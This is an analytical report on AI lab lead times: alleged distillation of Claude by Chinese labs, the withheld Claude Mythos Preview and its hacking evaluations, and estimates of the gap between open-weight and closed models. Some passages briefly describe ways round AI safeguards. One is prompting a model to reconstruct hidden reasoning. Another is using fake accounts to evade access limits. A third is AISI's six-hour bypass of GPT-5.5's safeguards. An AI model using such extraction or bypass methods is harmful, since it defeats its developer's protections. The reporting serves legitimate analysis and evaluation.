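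DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well through reinforcement learning as by copying R1. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs instead. Copying was both cheaper and more effective for a lab that can't afford a very large model.

Claude or GPT should be harder to copy than DeepSeek's R1, because R1 shows its full chain of thought. But copying a model doesn't require the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Epoch AI says the models copied from R1 used those probabilities, whereas DeepSeek describes ordinary training on text generated by R1, which any customer could do.

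### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* give details of the letter.

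| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Agentic tasks, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

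Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is one way to get reasoning from a model whose chain of thought is hidden.

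MiniMax's alleged campaign shows how quickly copying can start. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published only a summary of this evidence. It also competes with these companies and used the announcement to argue for tighter control of chips. But the basic claim, that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, is hardly in doubt. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found researchers openly describing the practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to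 teams short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and keep reusing it.

The US government repeated the accusation in April, when the White House warned in a memo of foreign models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In September, a joint advisory on distillation from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named the four companies Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but did not allege that the government had directed it.

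The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least two of the release dates don't fit. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month after R1, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't explain how DeepSeek built the original R1.

Their claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 fits the dates more easily. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so the data could have contributed, but only to the last stages of training.

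None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitments.

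Some prominent American developers also run their products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

### How much it helps

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thought it was unlikely to be the main factor, though she said the public evidence wasn't enough to establish how much it mattered.

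The published numbers only measure how much the labs asked, so we can't tell from them how much the labs' models improved. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is enough to make a real difference in post-training. For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples for Olmo 3. But even 400 billion tokens is less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so it can't replace building a good base model. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

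Some of the tokens may not have gone into training, because the US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming. Copied data can also make a student model worse, so working out how to use it is itself a research problem.

Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs by several times, but probably not tenfold. If the true figure were four, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could perform as if it had 40%. The guess rests on a few loosely comparable cases:

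- Some of the R1 copies needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach a given GPQA score, and the saving on MATH was far larger.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method.
- People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests.

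Lambert doubts that copying is decisive, mainly because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Producing these attempts takes most of the computing. The model being copied can still help by grading them, which Anthropic says is partly what DeepSeek used Claude for, but the lab training the new model has to pay for the rest of the computing.

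*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without a stronger model's outputs, though it accepts that they are an efficient way to get a student model started on reasoning. This argument seems more plausible than the US agencies' "core" claim, at least for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have published detailed reinforcement learning methods of their own.

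### When the best model isn't for sale

When a lab limits a model to approved organizations, rivals have almost no way to copy it through its outputs. Even tens of thousands of fake accounts would not give them access, and the lab could easily notice if an approved organization sent millions of similar prompts. Epoch AI lists restricted access among the main limits on what labs with little compute can gain from distillation.

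Rivals can still copy the models that a lab continues to sell. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. Alibaba's alleged campaign must therefore have relied mainly on weaker Claude models. Their outputs could have given Alibaba a better starting point, but not examples of what only Mythos could do.

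Lambert notes that a lab could also offer its best models only in its own products, but doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling access through the programming interface that other companies build on. The US agencies suggested a milder defense, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

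Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off access would set rivals back only temporarily and would hurt independent labs most, since big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Labs can also use strong open-weight models as teachers, which reduces their need for Claude or GPT, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*. But an open-weight teacher can't demonstrate a capability that no released model has, so a rival can match a withheld model only through its own research or one of the other routes.

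## How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead while withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, which left rivals little chance to distill it. The company was most worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. OpenAI released one 16 days later that scored about as well on early tests.

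### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking that a model wouldn't damage Anthropic's systems before letting staff use it widely.

The public learned of Mythos by accident on March 26, when Fortune found a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had finished training the model and that a few customers were already trying it. The draft described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Rivals could also learn from the draft that Mythos was larger than Anthropic's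 previous top models, but Nolan's report gives no other details about how Anthropic built it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave access to about 40 organizations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June it released a successor to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block security tasks, and to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards. The public could then use most of the abilities of a model of this class, but not the security skills that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

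| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos | 0 |
| March 24 | OpenAI tells staff it has finished the initial development of GPT-5.5 | 28 |
| March 26 | A leak reveals Mythos | 30 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 42 |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 105 |
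| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 142 |

### The first test results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos and GPT-5.5 before their launches. It used 95 security puzzles at four levels of difficulty and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulation. Mythos was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

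The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's comparison of the two models:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI published its results | between April 7 and 20 | April 30 |
| Expert-level puzzles solved | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Network simulation completed | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Average progress in the simulation | 22 of 32 steps | about 22 of 32 steps |

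The two sets of results therefore came out between 10 and 23 days apart. But OpenAI had already published some of AISI's figures on April 23, in its system card for GPT-5.5. At that point the model had solved 66.7% of the expert puzzles and completed the simulation once in ten attempts.

The differences between the models are too small to show which was better. The expert scores are all consistent with a set of 21 puzzles attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times out of 105 and Mythos 72 times. OpenAI's card gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5's score. The figures also changed between publications. AISI first reported 73% for Mythos on the expert puzzles, and by May it credited GPT-5.5 with three completed simulations instead of two.

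Both models were clearly better than the ones before them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, had solved 52.4% of the expert puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the simulation before Mythos, had averaged 16 steps.

### Why GPT-5.5 was not a response to Mythos

OpenAI had done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos. In late March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud and expected to have it ready in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Spud was GPT-5.5. Altman's message came two days before the leak about Mythos and two weeks before the announcement.

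Even a tip from inside Anthropic probably couldn't have prompted OpenAI to start Spud. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for only four weeks when Altman wrote to OpenAI's employees, which is very little time to plan and pretrain a frontier model. So OpenAI had almost certainly committed to Spud before anyone at Anthropic had used Mythos for everyday work.

The news about Mythos could still have affected the last stage of OpenAI's work on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had 30 days between Altman's message and the release, and could have used part of that time for extra security training. DeepSeek had needed only about two weeks of chip time to add reasoning to its V3 model. OpenAI could also have hurried the release. But it was already working on security skills. Nolan notes that in February, OpenAI had described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had trained directly to find software flaws. OpenAI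 also released GPT-5.5 about when Altman had said it would.

AISI thinks the two labs reached this level of hacking skill close together because it is largely a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, labs that are both building better general models will develop it at about the same time, even if neither is trying to match the other's security skills. The labs' near-simultaneous mathematics results fit the same explanation.

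The dates make it very unlikely that OpenAI built GPT-5.5 because of Mythos, but useful methods could still have passed between the two companies during the previous year.

They also put an upper limit of 58 days on Anthropic's lead at the level AISI first measured, counting from the first internal use of Mythos to the release of GPT-5.5. The lead was probably shorter, because OpenAI had a working model before it released one. Nearly 200 outside partners tried GPT-5.5 before its launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

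### The stronger version of Mythos

AISI's first results came from an early version of Mythos. On May 13, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version. This version completed the network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No other model had completed the second simulation.

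Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says the stronger version of Mythos that AISI tested was the one Anthropic had given its partners on April 7. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched a version that Anthropic had already improved on before the announcement. Because AISI's results for the stronger version came out later, Shah's (2026) statement in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" gives the misleading impression that OpenAI caught up in April and Anthropic pulled ahead again in May.

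Mythos's six completed runs to GPT-5.5's three would be weak evidence on their own. If the models were equally good, Mythos would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The second simulation makes luck a much less likely explanation, because equally good models would produce both results in Mythos's favor about 2% of the time.

### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

A test can also hide a difference between two models when both are close to the highest possible score. On CyberGym, models try to reproduce about 1,500 known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that the best models can't score much higher on this test, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Epoch found a much larger gap on newer, harder tests.

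AISI's simulated networks were also easier than most real ones, because they had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Two models that did equally well on them could still perform very differently against a well-protected target, and the companies' own tests on real software suggest that these two would. Anthropic reported that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 found promising flaws in well-protected software but didn't turn any of them into a complete working attack. The comparison is only rough, because the two competitors ran their tests separately.

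To get around the limits of any one test, Epoch AI combined about 15 of them into a single index, which mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

By this measure, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by about three and a half months of normal progress, not seven. At the earlier pace of progress, the best available model would have reached GPT-5.5's score in late July 2026 and Mythos's in about November. Since the two ranges overlap, the gap could be much smaller.

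Anthropic may have had little or no lead in *finding* flaws. In April, 21 organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in their software than their 2025 average, and in May 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several other AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. A security startup, AISLE, says even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

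Nobody outside the labs knows exactly when a rival matched the stronger version. On June 11, Epoch AI still considered it much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, so it stayed ahead of OpenAI's main public model for at least two months after the announcement. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security specialists. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. Given the problems with the test, that is weak evidence that OpenAI had caught up. OpenAI could also have caught up earlier with an unreleased model, such as the one behind its unit-distance result in May.

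It is also unclear when the public could first use such skills. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a less restricted version only to approved security specialists. But AISI's testers found a way around the public version's safeguards in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then made changes, though AISI couldn't confirm that the final version had fixed the problem.

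### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete the 32-step simulation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's testing center, reported on July 23 that K3 had succeeded in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had released K3 a week earlier and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The release came 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a shorter gap than the four to seven months by which AISI found that other recent open-weight models trailed closed ones on security tasks.

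K3 was further behind Mythos than its single success suggests. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, two months before it announced Mythos. By July, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most reliable ones completed the simulation in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. On a separate test of exploiting 41 known browser flaws, those models gained full control in about 20 cases, while K3 never did.

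K3's one success in ten matches the count OpenAI's card first gave for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 got about five steps further on average. Whether a model ever completes a task is therefore a poor measure of when it caught up.

Even if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, as the US agencies allege, those answers probably gave K3 little direct help with hacking, because Fable 5 blocked security tasks. They could have made K3 better at programming in general, which might have helped indirectly.

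K3 mattered more for who could use the skill. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the simulated attacks, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't later cut off a user's access. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. Just over three months later, a model that could sometimes complete the same simulated attack was about to become available to anyone with enough hardware to run it.

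## Measured lead times between labs

In July 2026, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of them at some other tasks. On Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building website front ends, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models overall, with a best guess of six months.

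Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on the tests used to measure it. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one distance hides which capabilities the models cover.

Researchers have still tried to estimate an average lead time, nearly always by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* page has the most recent figures. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity skills.

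| Estimate | Open-weight models covered | What the tests cover | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best since January 2023 | General ability | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | The best at the time | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 |
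| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | The best at the time | General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Security | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | The best at the time | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Security | 6 to 7 |

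### How Epoch AI measures the gap

Epoch AI calculates its index from more than 50 benchmarks and puts every model on one scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. For the 2025 estimate, its researchers plotted the best closed-model score and the best open-weight score over time. They then measured how much later open-weight models reached each score than closed models did, and averaged these delays across all scores.

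The 3.5-month average has a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap has varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For 2026 the researchers went through the calendar from January 1 to May 28 and did the same thing for each day:

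1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Find the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since then.

To decide what was significant, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably worse can still pass. When they required a higher score instead, the average lead rose from four months to six.

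A rough calculation supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in this period, and the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months.

### Who reached GPT-5's score, and when

Another way to measure a gap is to pick a score and time how long each lab takes to reach it. GPT-5 was the first model to reach 150 on the index, on August 7, 2025. These are the dates for four other labs, using the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026:

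| Lab | First model above 150 | Released | Score | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 155.3 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 155.1 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 |

The measured lead depends heavily on the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, so a threshold of 149 would have put Anthropic less than four months behind OpenAI.

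The 8.4-month gap for Kimi K2.6 also shrinks under other rules applied to the same index. K2.6 outscored every closed model released before Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before K2.6, so the stricter version of the day-by-day method gives a gap of five months. Under the generous version, K2.6 might be indistinguishable from any model released before February 5 because the margins of error are wide, and the gap would then be only 2.4 months.

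The comparison of 17 benchmarks also used thresholds, normally one for every five percentage points on each test. It produced about 110 measurements, such as the 4.3 months from o1-preview to DeepSeek's R1. Some models had not been run on every test, so the analysts, with help from Claude, judged whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner, and left out the cases where one probably would have.

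### Why private tests show larger gaps

In that comparison, open-weight models were nearly twice as far behind on the eight private tests, whose questions aren't freely available, as on the nine public ones. One likely reason is that published questions and answers end up in training data. A developer can also raise its score on a well-known test by training on tasks that closely resemble it. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively than closed labs.

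If so, the private tests measure the gap better, but even they may understate it for ordinary work. Labs train heavily on problems that a program can check, and these are also the easiest to make into tests. For other kinds of work, the big closed labs have more business customers to learn from.

But some of the difference may be an artifact of the testing. Testers often run Chinese developers' open-weight models through other hosting companies to keep private questions from the developers, and a faulty setup there lowers the score. OpenAI has had access to part of one private test, FrontierMath, which could have raised its models' scores. Private tests also tend to cover different subjects from public ones. All three tests in the comparison's "reasoning" category were private, so the comparison can't show whether secrecy or subject matter made the gap there so large.

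Difficulty matters as well. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro include these:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest math) | Public | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | Public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly private | 46% | 79% |
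| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 44% | 78% |

The math test is too easy to show a large gap. The security test has the widest gap, even though it is public. DeepSeek hadn't reported a score on it and may never have tried to do well on it.

### CAISI's method and its critics

CAISI borrows a technique from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

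chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The estimated abilities and difficulties are those that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success (10^(460/400)), so on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models only two months old.

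There are several reasons to doubt the eight months:

- CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro took only one test each in security and abstract reasoning, and these were two of its three worst results. Two tests out of nine therefore carried two-fifths of the weight, and CAISI had to estimate the security score from a sample of the tasks.
- The formula gives each model a single ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly equal to GPT-5.5 at math and far behind at translating programs, so one number describes it poorly.
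- Scores depend on the setup. In the later test of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the math problems and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.
- CAISI isn't a neutral party. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, calls it a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

In CAISI's favor, it committed to its tests before seeing the results. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's model on CAISI's own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty setup less likely. CAISI's estimate is close to the 8 to 10 months from private tests, so I see no strong sign that national interest distorted it.

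CAISI got its figure of six months for GLM-5.2 by matching the model to GPT-5.2. Chinese labs' apparent gain of two months between April and June could partly reflect a change in tests, since the GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't list ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek did badly. Z.ai claimed that its model was better than Claude Opus 4.7 at coding, which would put it at most two months behind, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

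### Security skills

UK AISI matched models by their results on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag seemed to be shrinking, since the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underrated them.

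These figures measure the age of the closed models that open-weight models have now matched, so they leave out any lead that open-weight models haven't yet closed. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in security skill that the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 hadn't matched either of them by June, so neither jump affects the four-to-seven-month estimate. K3 hadn't matched them in July either, though UK AISI and CAISI found that it scored 32% on the test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

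Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months would fit with open-weight developers taking longer to match the April jump. But the two figures come from different sets of tests, so they can't show a trend.

### Is the gap growing?

The evidence conflicts. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The increase from 3.5 to 4 months on the index is too small to be good evidence of a widening gap, given the wide range around the earlier figure and the change of method.

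In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent history into eras, each with its own set of tests, and time how long an open-weight model takes to match the closed model that started the era. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025, and 4.8 months for models that work as agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. They conclude that the time roughly halves with each era.

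This trend rests on only three eras and depends on which models are compared. If GPT-5.2 starts the agent era, the catch-up time is six months instead of 4.8. If the original R1 counts as a match for o1-preview, the catch-up time for the reasoning era falls to 4.3 months and there is no halving. Cloutier and colleagues excluded the original R1 because it was 12 points behind o1-preview on their combined score. They also concede that K3 beats Fable 5 on their tests, although they prefer Fable for their daily work.

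The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models, thezvi wrote, "but the months are denser now". The index figures support this. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of nearly 5.

### Gaps between the leading closed labs

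A lab's exclusive hold on a capability ends when the first rival matches it, and that rival is usually another closed lab. Epoch AI tracked which public model had the highest index score from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models have led since then, each for less than 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

This measures how long a single model leads, but a lab can lead for longer by replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then held it for another 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took over. OpenAI regained first place with o3 in April 2025 and kept it for seven months with a series of four models. Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12 times the record has passed from one lab to another since GPT-4.

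A lab can lead by less than the margin of error, because any higher score counts as a new leader. OpenAI led for seven months, for instance, but Google's updated Gemini 2.5 Pro came within about a point of o3 seven weeks after o3's release. Google's lag behind o3 was therefore either seven weeks or seven months, depending on whether a score within a point counts as a match.

Labs also release models more often now, which shortens each model's time in first place even if no rival is working faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

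The index also probably overstates Anthropic's lag behind GPT-5, which it puts at six months, because Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents while OpenAI and Google competed on math and science tests. Tests can instead understate a gap, as when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on early security tests but not on harder ones.

Since 2024, the nearest closed rival has usually been a few weeks to about six months behind the leading lab in general ability. The best open-weight developers have usually taken longer to catch up.

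### What the figures leave out

None of these measurements starts when a model first existed. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days (3.7 months) passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If an open-weight developer released a model that matched Fable 5 six months after Fable 5's release, and had finished that model a month earlier, the gap between the finished models would be 6 + 3.7 − 1 = 8.7 months.

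The figures also mostly leave out models that labs never release, or release only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists this omission among the reasons its estimate may be too low. GPT-5, for example, set the record on the index three weeks after OpenAI's Olympiad result but lacked the new methods behind it.

A lag in months is also weak evidence of what caused it. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, 5.7 months after GPT-5, and it scored only 2 points lower. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much less confidently, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much. If compute efficiency triples every year, 5.7 months of ordinary progress explains a factor of about 1.7 and leaves a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. Distillation, good engineering, training for the tests and a wrong estimate of GPT-5's compute could all have contributed,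 but the scores can't show how much each did.

### Mansfield's survey

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about new products and processes. Rivals typically knew about a development decision within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year, though processes tended to leak more slowly than products. The firms said the information spread through departing staff, conversations between engineers, professional meetings, suppliers, customers, patents and reverse engineering.

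Mansfield measured from a decision made inside the firm, which is closer to the start of a private lead than a release date is. But he measured only until rivals had the information, and they might still have needed years to build anything with it. The AI figures start and end later, running from a model's release until a rival has one that performs as well. Mansfield's survey also relied on firms' own guesses about what their competitors knew.

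AI developers seem to be faster than the firms Mansfield studied. Several have matched a rival's model within six months of its release, including training time, whereas Mansfield's firms took about a year just to find out how a competitor's product worked. AI projects are also shorter. The industrial projects Mansfield studied often took three years or more, so rivals often heard about them long before they were finished. If news of AI projects spread at the same pace, a lab that went from decision to release in less than a year would usually have its model out before rivals knew it was coming. OpenAI didn't keep o1 secret until its release, since the press reported on Q* ten months earlier.

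## Which advances are cheap to copy and which need matching compute

A rival can learn a technique from a conversation, but it still has to obtain the compute to train a model. How much a leak can help therefore depends on how much of a leading model's performance comes from technique rather than training compute.

### The MIT regression

Three MIT researchers tried to separate the two. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

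ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 when the score is 50%. The period term covers methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term covers what one company does better than others on average, which the researchers call its "secret sauce". This can include better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from. The residual covers whatever is specific to one model.

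They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period, which began in July 2024, had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first period, which ended in September 2023, after allowing for compute and developer. Dividing by β converts this gain into compute:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

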